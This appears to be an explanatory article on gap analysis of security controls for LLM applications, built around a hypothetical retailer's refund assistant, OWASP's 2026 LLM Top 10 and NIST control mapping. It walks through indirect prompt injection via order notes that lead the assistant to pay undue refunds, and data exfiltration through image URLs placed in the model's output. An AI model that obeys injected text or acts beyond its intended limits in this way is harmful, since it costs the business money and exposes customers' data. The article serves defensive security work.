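# Gap analysis of application security controls for large language model applications

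## LLM applications and the controls that security teams already have

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model that predicts how a given text continues. An LLM application is software that sends text or other data to such a model and uses the output. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three common designs: browser assistants that read web pages and act on them for the user, cloud services that developers call from their own programs, and business software such as customer service chatbots. Products often combine these designs.

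Most organisations that build LLM applications already run an application security programme. It consists of controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit security failures. Many organisations choose their controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, these organisations also have routines for planning the controls and assessing whether they work. NIST treats the catalogue as a foundation for AI systems too, because it considers the methods for managing their risks similar to those for other software. A gap analysis checks how far this is true of a particular application by comparing the existing controls with the ones the application needs and recording the difference.

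### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical retailer sells household goods online and runs a support assistant in its web chat. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for a refund.

The message first reaches ordinary program code. In the reference architecture in NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this code is an "orchestration library" that sits between the model and outside data sources and applications. It starts by assembling the context, which is everything the model receives for one request.

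The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions in plain language. The retailer's system prompt gives the assistant a name and a tone and sets out the refund rules, such as the rule that a person must approve any refund above £100. The earlier turns of the conversation and the customer's new message come next. The code then searches the retailer's help articles for passages about damaged goods and adds the best matches, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. It also fetches the order record, which lists items and prices and includes free-text notes written by customers at checkout, couriers at delivery, and support staff.

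By now the context holds text from several authors, some of them outside the company, and the customer sees very little of it. The part the customer doesn't see is called the hidden context, which here consists of the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the order record. It can contain more than the developers realise. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical shop assistant whose order API (the interface programs use to request order data) also sends session identifiers and internal customer numbers that the web page never displays. An attacker who asks the assistant for the order's technical details may receive those identifiers and numbers.

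The model can only produce text, so it requests a refund by writing the name of the refund tool, the order number and an amount in an agreed format. The surrounding code recognises the format, calls the refund function of the order API, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. NIST calls a system that works in such loops an agent. On the second pass, the model writes an answer, which the application displays in the chat window, and a confirmation email for a member of staff to send.

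The model's output has now taken effect in the refund tool and the customer's browser, and it will take effect again when the email is sent. Security engineers call such places sinks. An application may put the model's text into a web page, or build a command from it, without anyone checking. NIST warns that an attacker who can influence that text can then cause effects the developer did not plan for.

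### What the usual controls do

Web applications have faced hostile input for decades, and the standard defences are well documented. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains a long set of requirements called the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* lists 17 chapters in version 5.0.0, starting with encoding and validation and including separate chapters for authentication, session management and authorisation. The requirements come in three cumulative levels, and the second suits most business applications that handle sensitive data.

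Input validation checks that data has the expected form before a program uses it, such as that an order number has eight digits or that an uploaded file is an image. MDN's *Input validation* links the practice to attacks in which a site mistakenly runs submitted content as code or as a command. The checklist in OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* favours listing acceptable values over listing forbidden ones. Even for ordinary software, GitHub (2022) recommends validation to narrow what an attacker can send, but advises against relying on it as the main defence against injection.

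For web pages, the main defence is output encoding, which rewrites characters that have a special meaning at the destination. For example, it replaces the character that opens an HTML tag with a harmless code, so a script pasted into a product review appears as text and does not run. The right encoding depends on where the text is going, so OWASP's *ASVS Index* lists separate guides for web pages, directory services and operating-system commands. *Secure input handling*, a guide from Radboud University, recommends encoding at output rather than at input. Many web template engines encode output automatically.

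A web application firewall drops requests that match known attack patterns before they reach the application. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Secrets storage keeps passwords and access keys in a protected vault, out of the source code.

Security teams apply some controls before release. Code scanning tools search source code and third-party packages for known types of flaws. For example, GitHub provides a query for its CodeQL scanner that flags untrusted inputs to a Java web application that the programmer has not marked for validation. Under change control, a second person reviews and approves each change, and the team keeps a record of it.

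Once the application is running, rate limits cap how many requests one user can send in a given period. Logging records events so that staff can spot an attack or reconstruct it later. In a penetration test, hired specialists attack the application and report how they got in.

### Code and data in one channel

Several of these controls depend on software being able to tell code from data, an assumption that web developers rarely need to state. Suppose the retailer's order search pasted whatever a customer typed into a query in SQL, the language of most business databases. A customer could type a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true. The database would treat the quotation mark as the end of the search term and the rest as part of the command, and would return every customer's orders.

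eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* describes injection as untrusted input that runs as part of a command or query. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer gives the database a complete command with a placeholder in it and supplies the untrusted input separately. The database never parses that input as part of the command, so it cannot change what the command does.

The same remedy works for other flaws. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces cross-site scripting (an attacker's script running in another person's browser) to the same confusion, and notes that the fixes for all such flaws enforce a separation between data and instructions. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, likewise suggests a distinct parsing layer as the boundary between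 raw input and a program's internal data.

LLMs have no boundary between instructions and data. A model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely next token from all of it. The retailer's refund rules, the customer's complaint and the courier's note are all part of that sequence. Developers can label the parts, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the labels are also tokens, and the training does not guarantee that priority. Prompt injection is input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as the courier's note. Filters do not reliably catch prompt injection because an attacker can word it in countless ways.

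NIST compares the missing separation between instructions and data to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C agrees about the mechanism but calls the comparison dangerous because it will lead web developers to expect a similar fix. SQL injection can be properly fixed, but he sees a good chance that prompt injection never will be. For a gap analysis, his warning is more useful than the comparison, because a team that classifies prompt injection as "injection" and lists input validation as the control will record more protection than it has.

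Singh and colleagues find a related weakness in earlier surveys of web security, which generally assume deterministic processing (the same input always gives the same result) and clear trust boundaries. An LLM application may answer the same message differently each time, and its context can mix trusted and untrusted text. Controls that do not interpret text are less affected by this problem. A rate limit, for example, counts messages regardless of their wording.

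### Comparing a current state with a target state

Gap analysis is older than LLMs, and security teams have a standard form for it. NIST (2024) describes one in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a set of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A current profile states which outcomes an organisation achieves now, and to what extent. A target profile states which ones it wants and how it ranks them. The work has five steps:

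1. Decide the scope, which may be the whole organisation or one group of systems.
2. Gather policies, requirements and information about existing practice.
3. Write the two profiles.
4. Analyse the gaps between them and draw up an action plan.
5. Carry out the plan and update the profile.

The framework's outcomes apply to AI systems as they do to other technology.

NIST's (2024) quick-start guide to these profiles works through one row, for the outcome "configuration management practices are established and applied". The imaginary organisation has a written policy, but its staff follow the change process inconsistently, and some systems deviate from the approved settings or have none. It rates itself 3 out of 5. In the target state, every division has a plan, applies approved settings before release and monitors systems for unexpected changes, and named people approve or reject each change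 request. The differences become entries in the action plan, each with a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources.

The row puts evidence next to the rating, which is good practice for any gap analysis. It also shows how general the framework's outcomes are. For example, it is unclear whether a system prompt counts as configuration. Changing a few words in the prompt can alter who gets a refund, but a team that reads "configuration" narrowly could give itself a 5 without recording who edits the prompt.

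A finer unit is the attack path, which is one route from an untrusted source through the application to a harmful effect. One of the retailer's attack paths starts in a courier's note, passes through the order record and the model's context, and ends at the refund tool. Coverage is how well the controls on a path prevent or limit the harm. A gap is a path with no control, a control that does not fit the risk, or a control that nobody has shown to work.

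An organisation can base its target profile on a community profile, a baseline that many organisations share. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a community profile for AI, but it was published in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, so the target may still change. One of its three focus areas is securing the AI systems that an organisation brings in, with customer service among the examples, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

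NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI system. In October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the overlay for LLM assistants as a proposed use case. The name follows an executive order of September 2026, under which US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. OWASP (2026) updated its list of the failures themselves, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, in August.

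### The retailer's twelve controls

The retailer's assistant currently runs behind twelve controls that the security team built for the web shop before the assistant existed.

| Control | What it does at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Drops requests to the shop and the chat that match known attack patterns |
| Schema validation | Accepts a chat request only if its fields have the expected names, types and lengths |
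| Template encoding | Neutralises special characters when the shop's page templates insert text |
| Browser content policy | Limits the sites from which a customer's browser may load scripts, images and other resources |
| Single sign-on | Gives customers and staff one sign-in for the shop, the chat and the support desk |
| Order-API authorisation | Checks on every call that the order belongs to the signed-in customer |
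| Secrets vault | Stores the access keys for the model provider, the order system and the payment service |
| Code review | Requires a second developer's approval before a code change goes live |
| Dependency scanning | Compares third-party packages with lists of known flaws |
| Request-count limit | Caps the number of chat messages a customer can send per minute |
| Central logging | Collects records from the web servers, the sign-in service and the order API |
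| Yearly penetration test | Brings in outside specialists to attack the shop |

The order API handles a refund call from the assistant like any other call. It checks who owns the order but not whether the refund follows the rules, because those rules, including the £100 limit, exist only in the system prompt.

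## The risk lists that controls are compared with

The retailer needs to know what can go wrong in an LLM application to judge whether its twelve controls are enough. A risk list is a published set of categories for these failures, and the usual starting point is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications.

OWASP first published the list in 2023. It released the second edition, titled "2025", in November 2024 and the third, the 2026 edition, in August 2026. The document contains explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. OWASP credits the work to hundreds of security experts. The list has no legal force, but according to Respan, which sells testing tools for LLM applications, auditors and corporate buyers treat such OWASP material as a baseline.

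### The ten categories of the 2026 edition

Each category has a code that combines its rank with the year of the edition, such as LLM01:2026. The short descriptions below draw on summaries from Respan and from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

| 2026 code | Category | Meaning | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
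| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log or a tool call | 2 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | The application lets unexpected or manipulated output trigger damaging actions | 6 |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | An outside model, dataset or software component is unsafe or is not what its supplier claims | 3 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker plants harmful behaviour in a model or in the data it learns from or retrieves | 4 |
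| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, degrades the service or lets an attacker copy the model | 10 |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a person, a workflow or an agent | 9 |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts or reconstructs parts of the context that the application does not show | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the similarity search that picks text for the context | 8 |
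| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes model output to another component without proper checks | 5 |

Some entries describe ways into an application, such as prompt injection, while others describe results, such as sensitive information disclosure. One attack can involve both. Suppose a courier's note causes the retailer's assistant to pay a refund that nobody owes. The attack enters through prompt injection and does its damage through excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Here the cause is excessive autonomy, because the order API will pay a refund of any size without a person's approval.

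Some risks are easy to confuse, such as improper output handling and misinformation. Improper output handling is the unsafe use of output, whether or not the output is true, while misinformation is output that is wrong, even if the application displays it safely.

The 2026 edition has no wholly new category. Respan reports that OWASP placed newer attacks under existing headings because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list without any benefit. It put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, and the use of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to remove safety behaviour under poisoning. An entry with the same name can therefore cover more than it did in 2025.

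### How OWASP arrived at the order

Earlier editions ranked the categories by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project built classifiers to read and sort these records. Of the records, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail. The vote then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and think one noisy year of data should not overturn it.

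The vote and the incident data largely matched on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. They differed sharply on two other categories. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a maker of security scanners that quotes the document at length, describes this as the widest gap on the list.

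OWASP's explanation for misinformation is that model output now drives decisions and tool calls, so that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The retailer's assistant could do this without an attacker if it misread the refund rules and paid out. The choice of sources may also have contributed. A database of AI harms is likely to include chatbots that gave bad information, whether or not anyone attacked them, while a security team answering a survey may not think of a wrong answer as a security incident.

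The published weights alone do not explain why prompt injection stayed first. If the project had taken a weighted average of each category's positions in the vote and the data, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. So the project probably either combined something finer than positions, such as scores in which a large lead in the vote counts for more than one place, or adjusted the result by judgement.

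By the same arithmetic, the data could do little to raise misinformation's rank. A category that voters placed tenth and the data placed first would score 7.75, because the data had only a quarter of the weight. Even the worst incident record would therefore leave that category in the lower half of the list. Misinformation came seventh.

### Why so few prompt injection incidents?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). By this explanation, the count understates the risk because it leaves out attacks that well-defended organisations stopped.

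This is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because other causes would produce the same low number. The classifiers may have categorised injection attacks by their results. If injected text makes an assistant leak customer records, a short public report may mention only the leak, so the incident counts as sensitive information disclosure. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many organisations use, so an attack on one retailer's private assistant may never get an entry. Some victims will also not notice that a courier's note changed what the assistant did.

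This explanation also conflicts somewhat with OWASP's other advice. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, reports that OWASP admits in its entry on prompt injection that no reliable prevention exists. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If both are right, the defences that keep incidents out of the databases probably work by limiting what a manipulated model can do. Injections would still succeed but would do too little damage to be reported publicly.

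Two studies would help to settle the matter. In the first, people would reread a sample of the 6,639 incidents and record how each attack began separately from what it caused. If many incidents under other headings began with injected text, the low count would be due more to classification than to defence. In the second, organisations would pool private logs that include attempts that were blocked or did no harm. If defences explain the low count, the logs should show many attempts everywhere and clearly more successes at organisations with weak defences. If weakly defended organisations had good monitoring but saw hardly any successful attacks, that explanation would be doubtful.

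The first study needs records with the right fields, and a separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, shows what they could look like. It stores each entry's attack vector, impact and OWASP categories in separate fields, and an entry can have several categories. It also distinguishes real-world incidents from research and red-team findings (the results of authorised test attacks).

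That dataset also shows how raw totals can mislead. It includes attacks that only researchers have demonstrated, and it has one entry for every probe in garak, a program that scans LLMs for vulnerabilities. It leaves out harms that involve only bias or unfairness. In a corpus built on these rules, prompt injection would probably look much more common and misinformation less common, even with no change in what happens to real applications.

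The low number of recorded incidents is a poor reason for the retailer to treat prompt injection as a small risk. The vote is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often attacks succeed.

### Rank and an organisation's own priorities

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list, but OWASP widened the entry. It now includes insecure code written by AI assistants, terminals and code editors that act on escape sequences (control codes hidden in text), and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in the model's output. An attacker can steal data through such a program by getting the model to write an image address that contains, for example, a customer's order number. When the program fetches the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server.

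Advait Patel, a security engineer who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the fall is "a relative move on a crowded list", meaning that output handling is still a risk but the categories above it have become more urgent. HackerDNA instead says output handling fell because web developers already understand the problem and can fix it with familiar encoding and validation. If so, the low rank should reassure only teams that have applied that fix to their model's output.

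*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, finds that excessive agency, by contrast, rose to third without any notable addition to its text. The company concludes that a risk OWASP had already described has now surfaced in practice. A change of rank is therefore no guide to whether a team must reread an entry, since another entry fell even though its text grew.

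Even a perfect ranking would describe LLM applications in general. Data and model poisoning is in fifth place, but the retailer rents its model and trains nothing, so most of that risk is for its supplier to handle. The retailer's remaining risk is mainly that someone tampers with the help articles the assistant retrieves. Improper output handling is in tenth place, but the assistant's text reaches a chat window, a refund tool and an email, so the retailer has good reason to check output handling first.

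The type of application also affects how well one objection to the high rank of excessive agency holds. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so limiting its agency may make it less secure. That may be a fair point about agents that maintain software, but it has little force for a shop assistant, which has no flaws to repair and gains no security from being able to pay unlimited refunds.

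### Codes that change meaning between editions

Because the codes follow the ranking, eight of the ten now refer to a different category than they did in 2025. Improper output handling was LLM02 in 2023 (then called Insecure Output Handling), became LLM05 in 2025 and is LLM10 in 2026. LLM05 now refers to data and model poisoning.

Suppose the retailer's team made a table of risks and controls in 2025 and wrote "LLM05: template encoding, covered", which was reasonable for the shop's own page templates. A reader who compares that entry with the 2026 list will conclude that replacing special characters in HTML protects the retailer against poisoned data. Another row might read "LLM10: request-count limit", because LLM10:2025 was unbounded consumption. Under the 2026 numbering, that row implies that a cap on messages per minute makes the model's output safe. Both rows are filled in, so a reviewer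 who checks only for empty cells will miss the mismatch.

The incident dataset mentioned above carries the same risk. Its records contain codes such as "LLM06" without a year, and the edition they refer to, 2025, appears only in the documentation. Someone who merges them with newer records could count cases of excessive agency as unbounded consumption.

The remedy is to pin the version by writing the year in every code and recording which document the team used, since a link is not enough. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that on 5 and 12 August 2026 OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and stated that there was no newer one, although the 2026 edition was already available elsewhere on the site. The new edition was dated 3 August on the download page and 4 August on its cover, and by 12 August the date field in the document read "to be determined".

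Pinning the edition prevents misreadings, but a team that moves to the new edition has to do more than update the numbers. System Prompt Leakage (LLM07:2025) corresponds to Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026), which also covers material such as tool descriptions. A team that judged the old entry "covered" after looking only at its system prompt still has to assess this other material.

### Lists that describe agents and attackers

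OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its codes begin with ASI, and its entries include hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of its tools and poisoning of its memory. The 2026 LLM list is the first to define where each list applies. Invicti explains that the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. OWASP says that neither list is complete on its own.

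Utter (2026), writing for the network security vendor A10 Networks in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, assigns one list to a model layer and the other to an execution layer. This distinction is easy to remember but somewhat misleading, because the model-layer list includes improper output handling, which is a fault in the ordinary code around the model. The retailer's assistant doesn't fit neatly into either layer. It is part of a web chat, but it can also pay out money and then act on the result, so the team needs both lists.

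ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public knowledge base from MITRE that organises attacks by tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. It follows the method of ATT&CK, MITRE's older matrix of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Prompt injection, for example, is technique AML.T0051, and its indirect form is AML.T0051.001. ATLAS suits an attack path better than a top-ten category does, because an analyst can label each step from the courier's note to the refund.

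ATLAS relies on documented attacks, so its entries have a factual basis but tend to lag behind new designs. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) found gaps in how ATLAS covers attacks that use images or audio and systems in which several agents work together. MITRE may have filled some of these gaps since that review in December 2025.

NIST intends its taxonomy of attacks to give standards and practice guides a common language. The 2025 edition divided AI systems into predictive and generative ones. NIST (2026) released the draft of its successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on attacks against agents and adds a new index for them. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

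Under these headings, the retailer's attacker wants money, can write a delivery note but cannot edit the system prompt, and may or may not know that the assistant has a refund tool. A tester needs all three details to build a realistic attack, and a top-ten category includes none of them. Because the text is still a draft, a team that cites it now should say it used the November version.

The draft also uses an unfamiliar term for its subject, "Agentic SI Systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that the executive order of 29 September 2026 prescribes for US agencies. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*) and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

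The switch is incomplete. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. It also points out that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST does not use the term that way here, and the retailer's support assistant would count as an SI system. Anyone searching for US guidance should try both terms. The abbreviation can be confusing because SI has long been the code for the "System and Information Integrity" controls in SP 800-53.

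### From a list of risks to a catalogue of controls

All of these publications describe failures or attacks. A control catalogue instead sets out measures that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. In the catalogue SP 800-53, for example, control AC-6 (least privilege) requires an organisation to give users and programs only the access they need for their tasks. An assessor can test this at the retailer by listing everything the assistant's account can do in the order system. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, is a catalogue written for AI systems and also assigns responsibilities to different parties.

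No single test covers "excessive agency" as a whole. Least privilege, a spending limit in an order API and a human approval step each reduce it, but a team could have any one of these and still be exposed. Least privilege also limits the damage from prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data. Risks and controls don't match one to one, so a team cannot turn a risk list into a control plan by writing one measure beside each heading.

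OWASP's entries include advice on mitigation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, for excessive agency, OWASP advises minimising the tools an agent can use and each tool's functions and permissions. It also reports that the mitigations for sensitive information disclosure are tiered so that teams can adopt them gradually. But a team told to minimise permissions must still decide how few are enough, what evidence to keep and who signs off.

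Chang and colleagues make a similar complaint. They credit the OWASP lists with turning scattered research into accessible categories that teams can test, but criticize each list for deliberately stopping at ten prominent risks. They say the lists include little on the stages of a system's life or on harmful content, and not enough detail on how attacks appear in practice. They also find the lists "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective", meaning hard to turn into controls.

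Cisco has an interest in this comparison because the paper making it introduces Cisco's own framework. In the paper's table, that framework gets a "yes" on all seven dimensions, while OWASP gets one "yes", for AI security, three "partial" ratings and three "no" ratings. Cisco's taxonomy is more detailed, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. But it too classifies threats, so a team that adopts it still has to find the controls.

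The criticism also predates the 2026 edition. The paper cites the 2023 list and uses that list's name for the output handling entry. One of the "no" ratings was for attacks that combine text with images or sound, which OWASP has since added to its prompt injection entry. The criticism that the list is too narrow still applies, because it is limited to ten entries.

On the conversion into controls, the 2026 edition offers a partial answer. The 2025 edition had framework links under each entry. OWASP has replaced them with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine external frameworks and states which version of each it used. Invicti lists the nine:

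- MITRE's ATLAS, its ATT&CK matrix and CWE, its catalogue of software weaknesses;
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, the companion profile for generative AI;
- OWASP's agentic list, its list of data security risks for generative AI and its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities;
- the CSA AI Controls Matrix.

Only the last of these is a control catalogue in the sense used here. The MITRE entries describe attacks and weaknesses, and the OWASP entries add further risks and a way to score them. The two NIST documents guide risk management and suggest actions, but they do not replace SP 800-53, the control catalogue that many security teams use every day. The appendix omits SP 800-53, but OWASP (2026) names "NIST" among the mapped frameworks, so a reader could easily assume that the catalogue is included.

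An organisation that works with the CSA matrix can look up candidate controls for each risk in the appendix. One that works with SP 800-53, as the retailer might, has to match risks to controls itself or use other help, such as OWASP's separate crosswalk tool or the overlays that NIST is writing. The appendix links risks to controls in general terms, so it cannot show whether the retailer has a given control on the route from the courier's note to the refund tool.

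## Building the map from risks to controls

To find out whether the assistant has the right controls in the right places, the retailer's team has to map its own application. The work has seven steps:

1. List the organisation's LLM applications.
2. Draw each application's data flows.
3. Turn each risk category into attack paths.
4. List the existing controls, with the place where each one runs and the evidence that it works.
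5. Link the controls to the paths.
6. Score the coverage of each path.
7. Rank the gaps.

All the retailer's counts and scores below are invented.

### From an inventory to attack paths

The inventory has to include applications that nobody reported to the security team. The team can find them through invoices from model providers, access keys in the secrets vault and logs of network traffic to the providers' addresses. Browser assistants that staff installed themselves may not appear in any of these records, so the team also checks the software on company laptops. For each application, it records the purpose, the model and its supplier, the users, the data the application reads, the tools it can call and where its output goes. The retailer finds only the support assistant.

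The data-flow drawing shows every source of text in the context, everyone who can write to that source, and every sink. The assistant has five sources: chat messages, the system prompt, help articles, the order record and the results of tool calls. Its three sinks are the chat window, the refund tool and the confirmation email. Identifying the writers needs the most care, because an engineer who labels the order record "internal database" will probably treat it as trusted, even though customers and couriers write notes in it.

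Five sources and three sinks make 15 pairs, each a candidate attack path. The team crosses out the impossible ones and asks what harm could follow from the rest. Pairing sources with sinks misses paths that don't begin with text in the context. For example, a flawed software package can arrive through the supply chain, and a thief with the model provider's access key can use it without going through the chat. So the team also goes through the ten OWASP categories and asks how each could occur in this application. For misinformation, which needs no attacker, the team treats the model as the untrusted source.

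A useful description of a path names the writer, the entry point, the sink and the harm. "Prompt injection" is too vague to check. The team could check every step if the description said that a customer types an instruction into the delivery notes at checkout, the code adds the notes to the context, and the model refunds an order that arrived intact.

The team also needs a rule for how finely to split paths. The retailer treats two routes as one path if they lead to the same harm and the same controls could stop them. Notes from customers and couriers end up in the same order record and can trigger the same refund, so they form one path. When a path belongs to two categories, as this one does, the retailer files it once, under the category where it begins, and tags it with the other. These rules produce 24 paths.

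### Where each control runs

The retailer has already described what its twelve controls do. The map also needs to show where each one runs, because a control protects only the paths that pass through that place. Template encoding runs in the shop's page templates, but a separate script draws the chat window, so the assistant's answers bypass the encoding. The request-count limit runs where messages enter the chat, so it doesn't count the model and tool calls the assistant makes after each message. Central logging collects records from the order API, so it would capture an undue refund but not the note that caused it.

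Beside the location, the team records its evidence for the control. A policy document shows that someone decided to adopt the control, and a configuration file shows that it is switched on, but only a test can show that it stops an attack on the assistant. Each piece of evidence needs a date and the prompt and model versions it applies to, because a change to the prompt or model can make an old result irrelevant.

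### What a link means

Published mappings often fail at linking controls to paths. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) observes that many mappings record that two items are related but not how. A reader can't tell whether the items are equivalent, one is a prerequisite for the other, or they merely overlap.

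The document sets out NIST's method for avoiding this. Before linking anything, the mapper writes down who will use the mapping and why, what types of items it compares, which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. The retailer could write, "The security team needs to know which of its controls directly limit the harm on each of the assistant's attack paths." The word "directly" is there because Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, since a map full of weak links loses its value.

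The mapper then chooses a style of relationship. One style uses five relationship types from set theory. To apply them here, let A be the set of all the ways the harm on an attack path can occur, and let B be the set of everything a control stops.

| Relationship | Meaning | Retailer's example | Coverage on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A equals B | The control stops exactly these harms | A proposed limit on the assistant's refunds, compared with the path "the assistant pays more than the limit" | Full |
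| A is a subset of B | The control stops all these harms and others too | Order-API authorisation, compared with "a customer reads a stranger's order through the chat" | Full |
| A is a superset of B | The control stops some of these harms and nothing else | The request-count limit, compared with "a customer runs up the model bill" | Partial |
| A intersects with B | The control stops some of these harms and also some unrelated ones | Order-API authorisation, compared with "an order note triggers an undue refund" | Partial |
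| No relationship | The control stops none of these harms | Template encoding, compared with the same refund path | None |

A control fully covers a risk only if it prevents every attack the risk includes. Partial overlap guarantees only that it prevents at least one of them. On the refund path, for example, order-API authorisation prevents a manipulated model from refunding a stranger's order, but not from issuing an undue refund on the attacker's own order, which is the refund the attacker wants. A spreadsheet that only ticks the risk as covered hides this gap.

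Partial links are also hard to combine. Suppose the team has ten test attacks for a path and two controls that each stop six of them. Together the controls might stop all ten, or they might stop the same six, and the team can't tell which from the separate figures.

A gap analysis cannot safely chain partial links through a published table. If a control overlaps with an entry in SP 800-53, and that entry overlaps with an OWASP risk, the control and the risk may not overlap. For example, the set {1, 2} overlaps with {2, 3}, which overlaps with {3, 4}, but {1, 2} and {3, 4} share no member.

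The type of relationship also depends on the basis of comparison. A mapper can compare the wording of two items (a syntactic rationale), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues illustrate this with two NIST statements about managing identities and credentials, which differ only in that one has "users" where the other has "individuals" and the last few words are in a different order. The statements intersect when compared by wording, but are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

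A gap analysis needs to compare controls by what they do. "Information input validation" in SP 800-53 sounds almost the same as advice to "validate prompts", but checking that an order number has eight digits does not detect a hostile instruction written in ordinary English.

The five types are limited here because they suit sets of mostly similar items, such as two versions of one standard. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping* uses them this way, to compare a control catalogue with other sets of requirements. Attack paths and controls are different kinds of thing, and Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach provides no way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. Applying the types to attack paths is therefore an adaptation. It works as long as the links vary, but the label carries little information if nearly every link is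 an intersection.

In that case, NIST's "supportive" style may be more useful. It records that one item helps to achieve another, and whether the supporting item is an example of how to achieve the goal, an integral part of it, or something that must precede it. For the goal "a person approves every refund above £100", staff sign-in must precede it, because the system has to identify the approver. A check in the order API could be integral to it, because all the assistant's refunds pass through that API. An intersection can't be converted into one of these relationships automatically, because it shows that two items overlap but not how, so someone has to examine the pair again.

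Scarfone and colleagues also advise mapping a representative sample first and having other experts review it, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. They suggest writing each link as a full sentence. Reviewers can easily see that "Order-API authorisation is one way of stopping a note from triggering an undue refund on the customer's own order" is false, but they could miss the same error in several reviews if it were recorded only as a tick in a table cell.

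### The OWASP crosswalk

A team can start from an existing crosswalk, a table that links entries in one list or catalogue to entries in another. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Its stated uses include finding the controls for a specific risk and assessing gaps in coverage.

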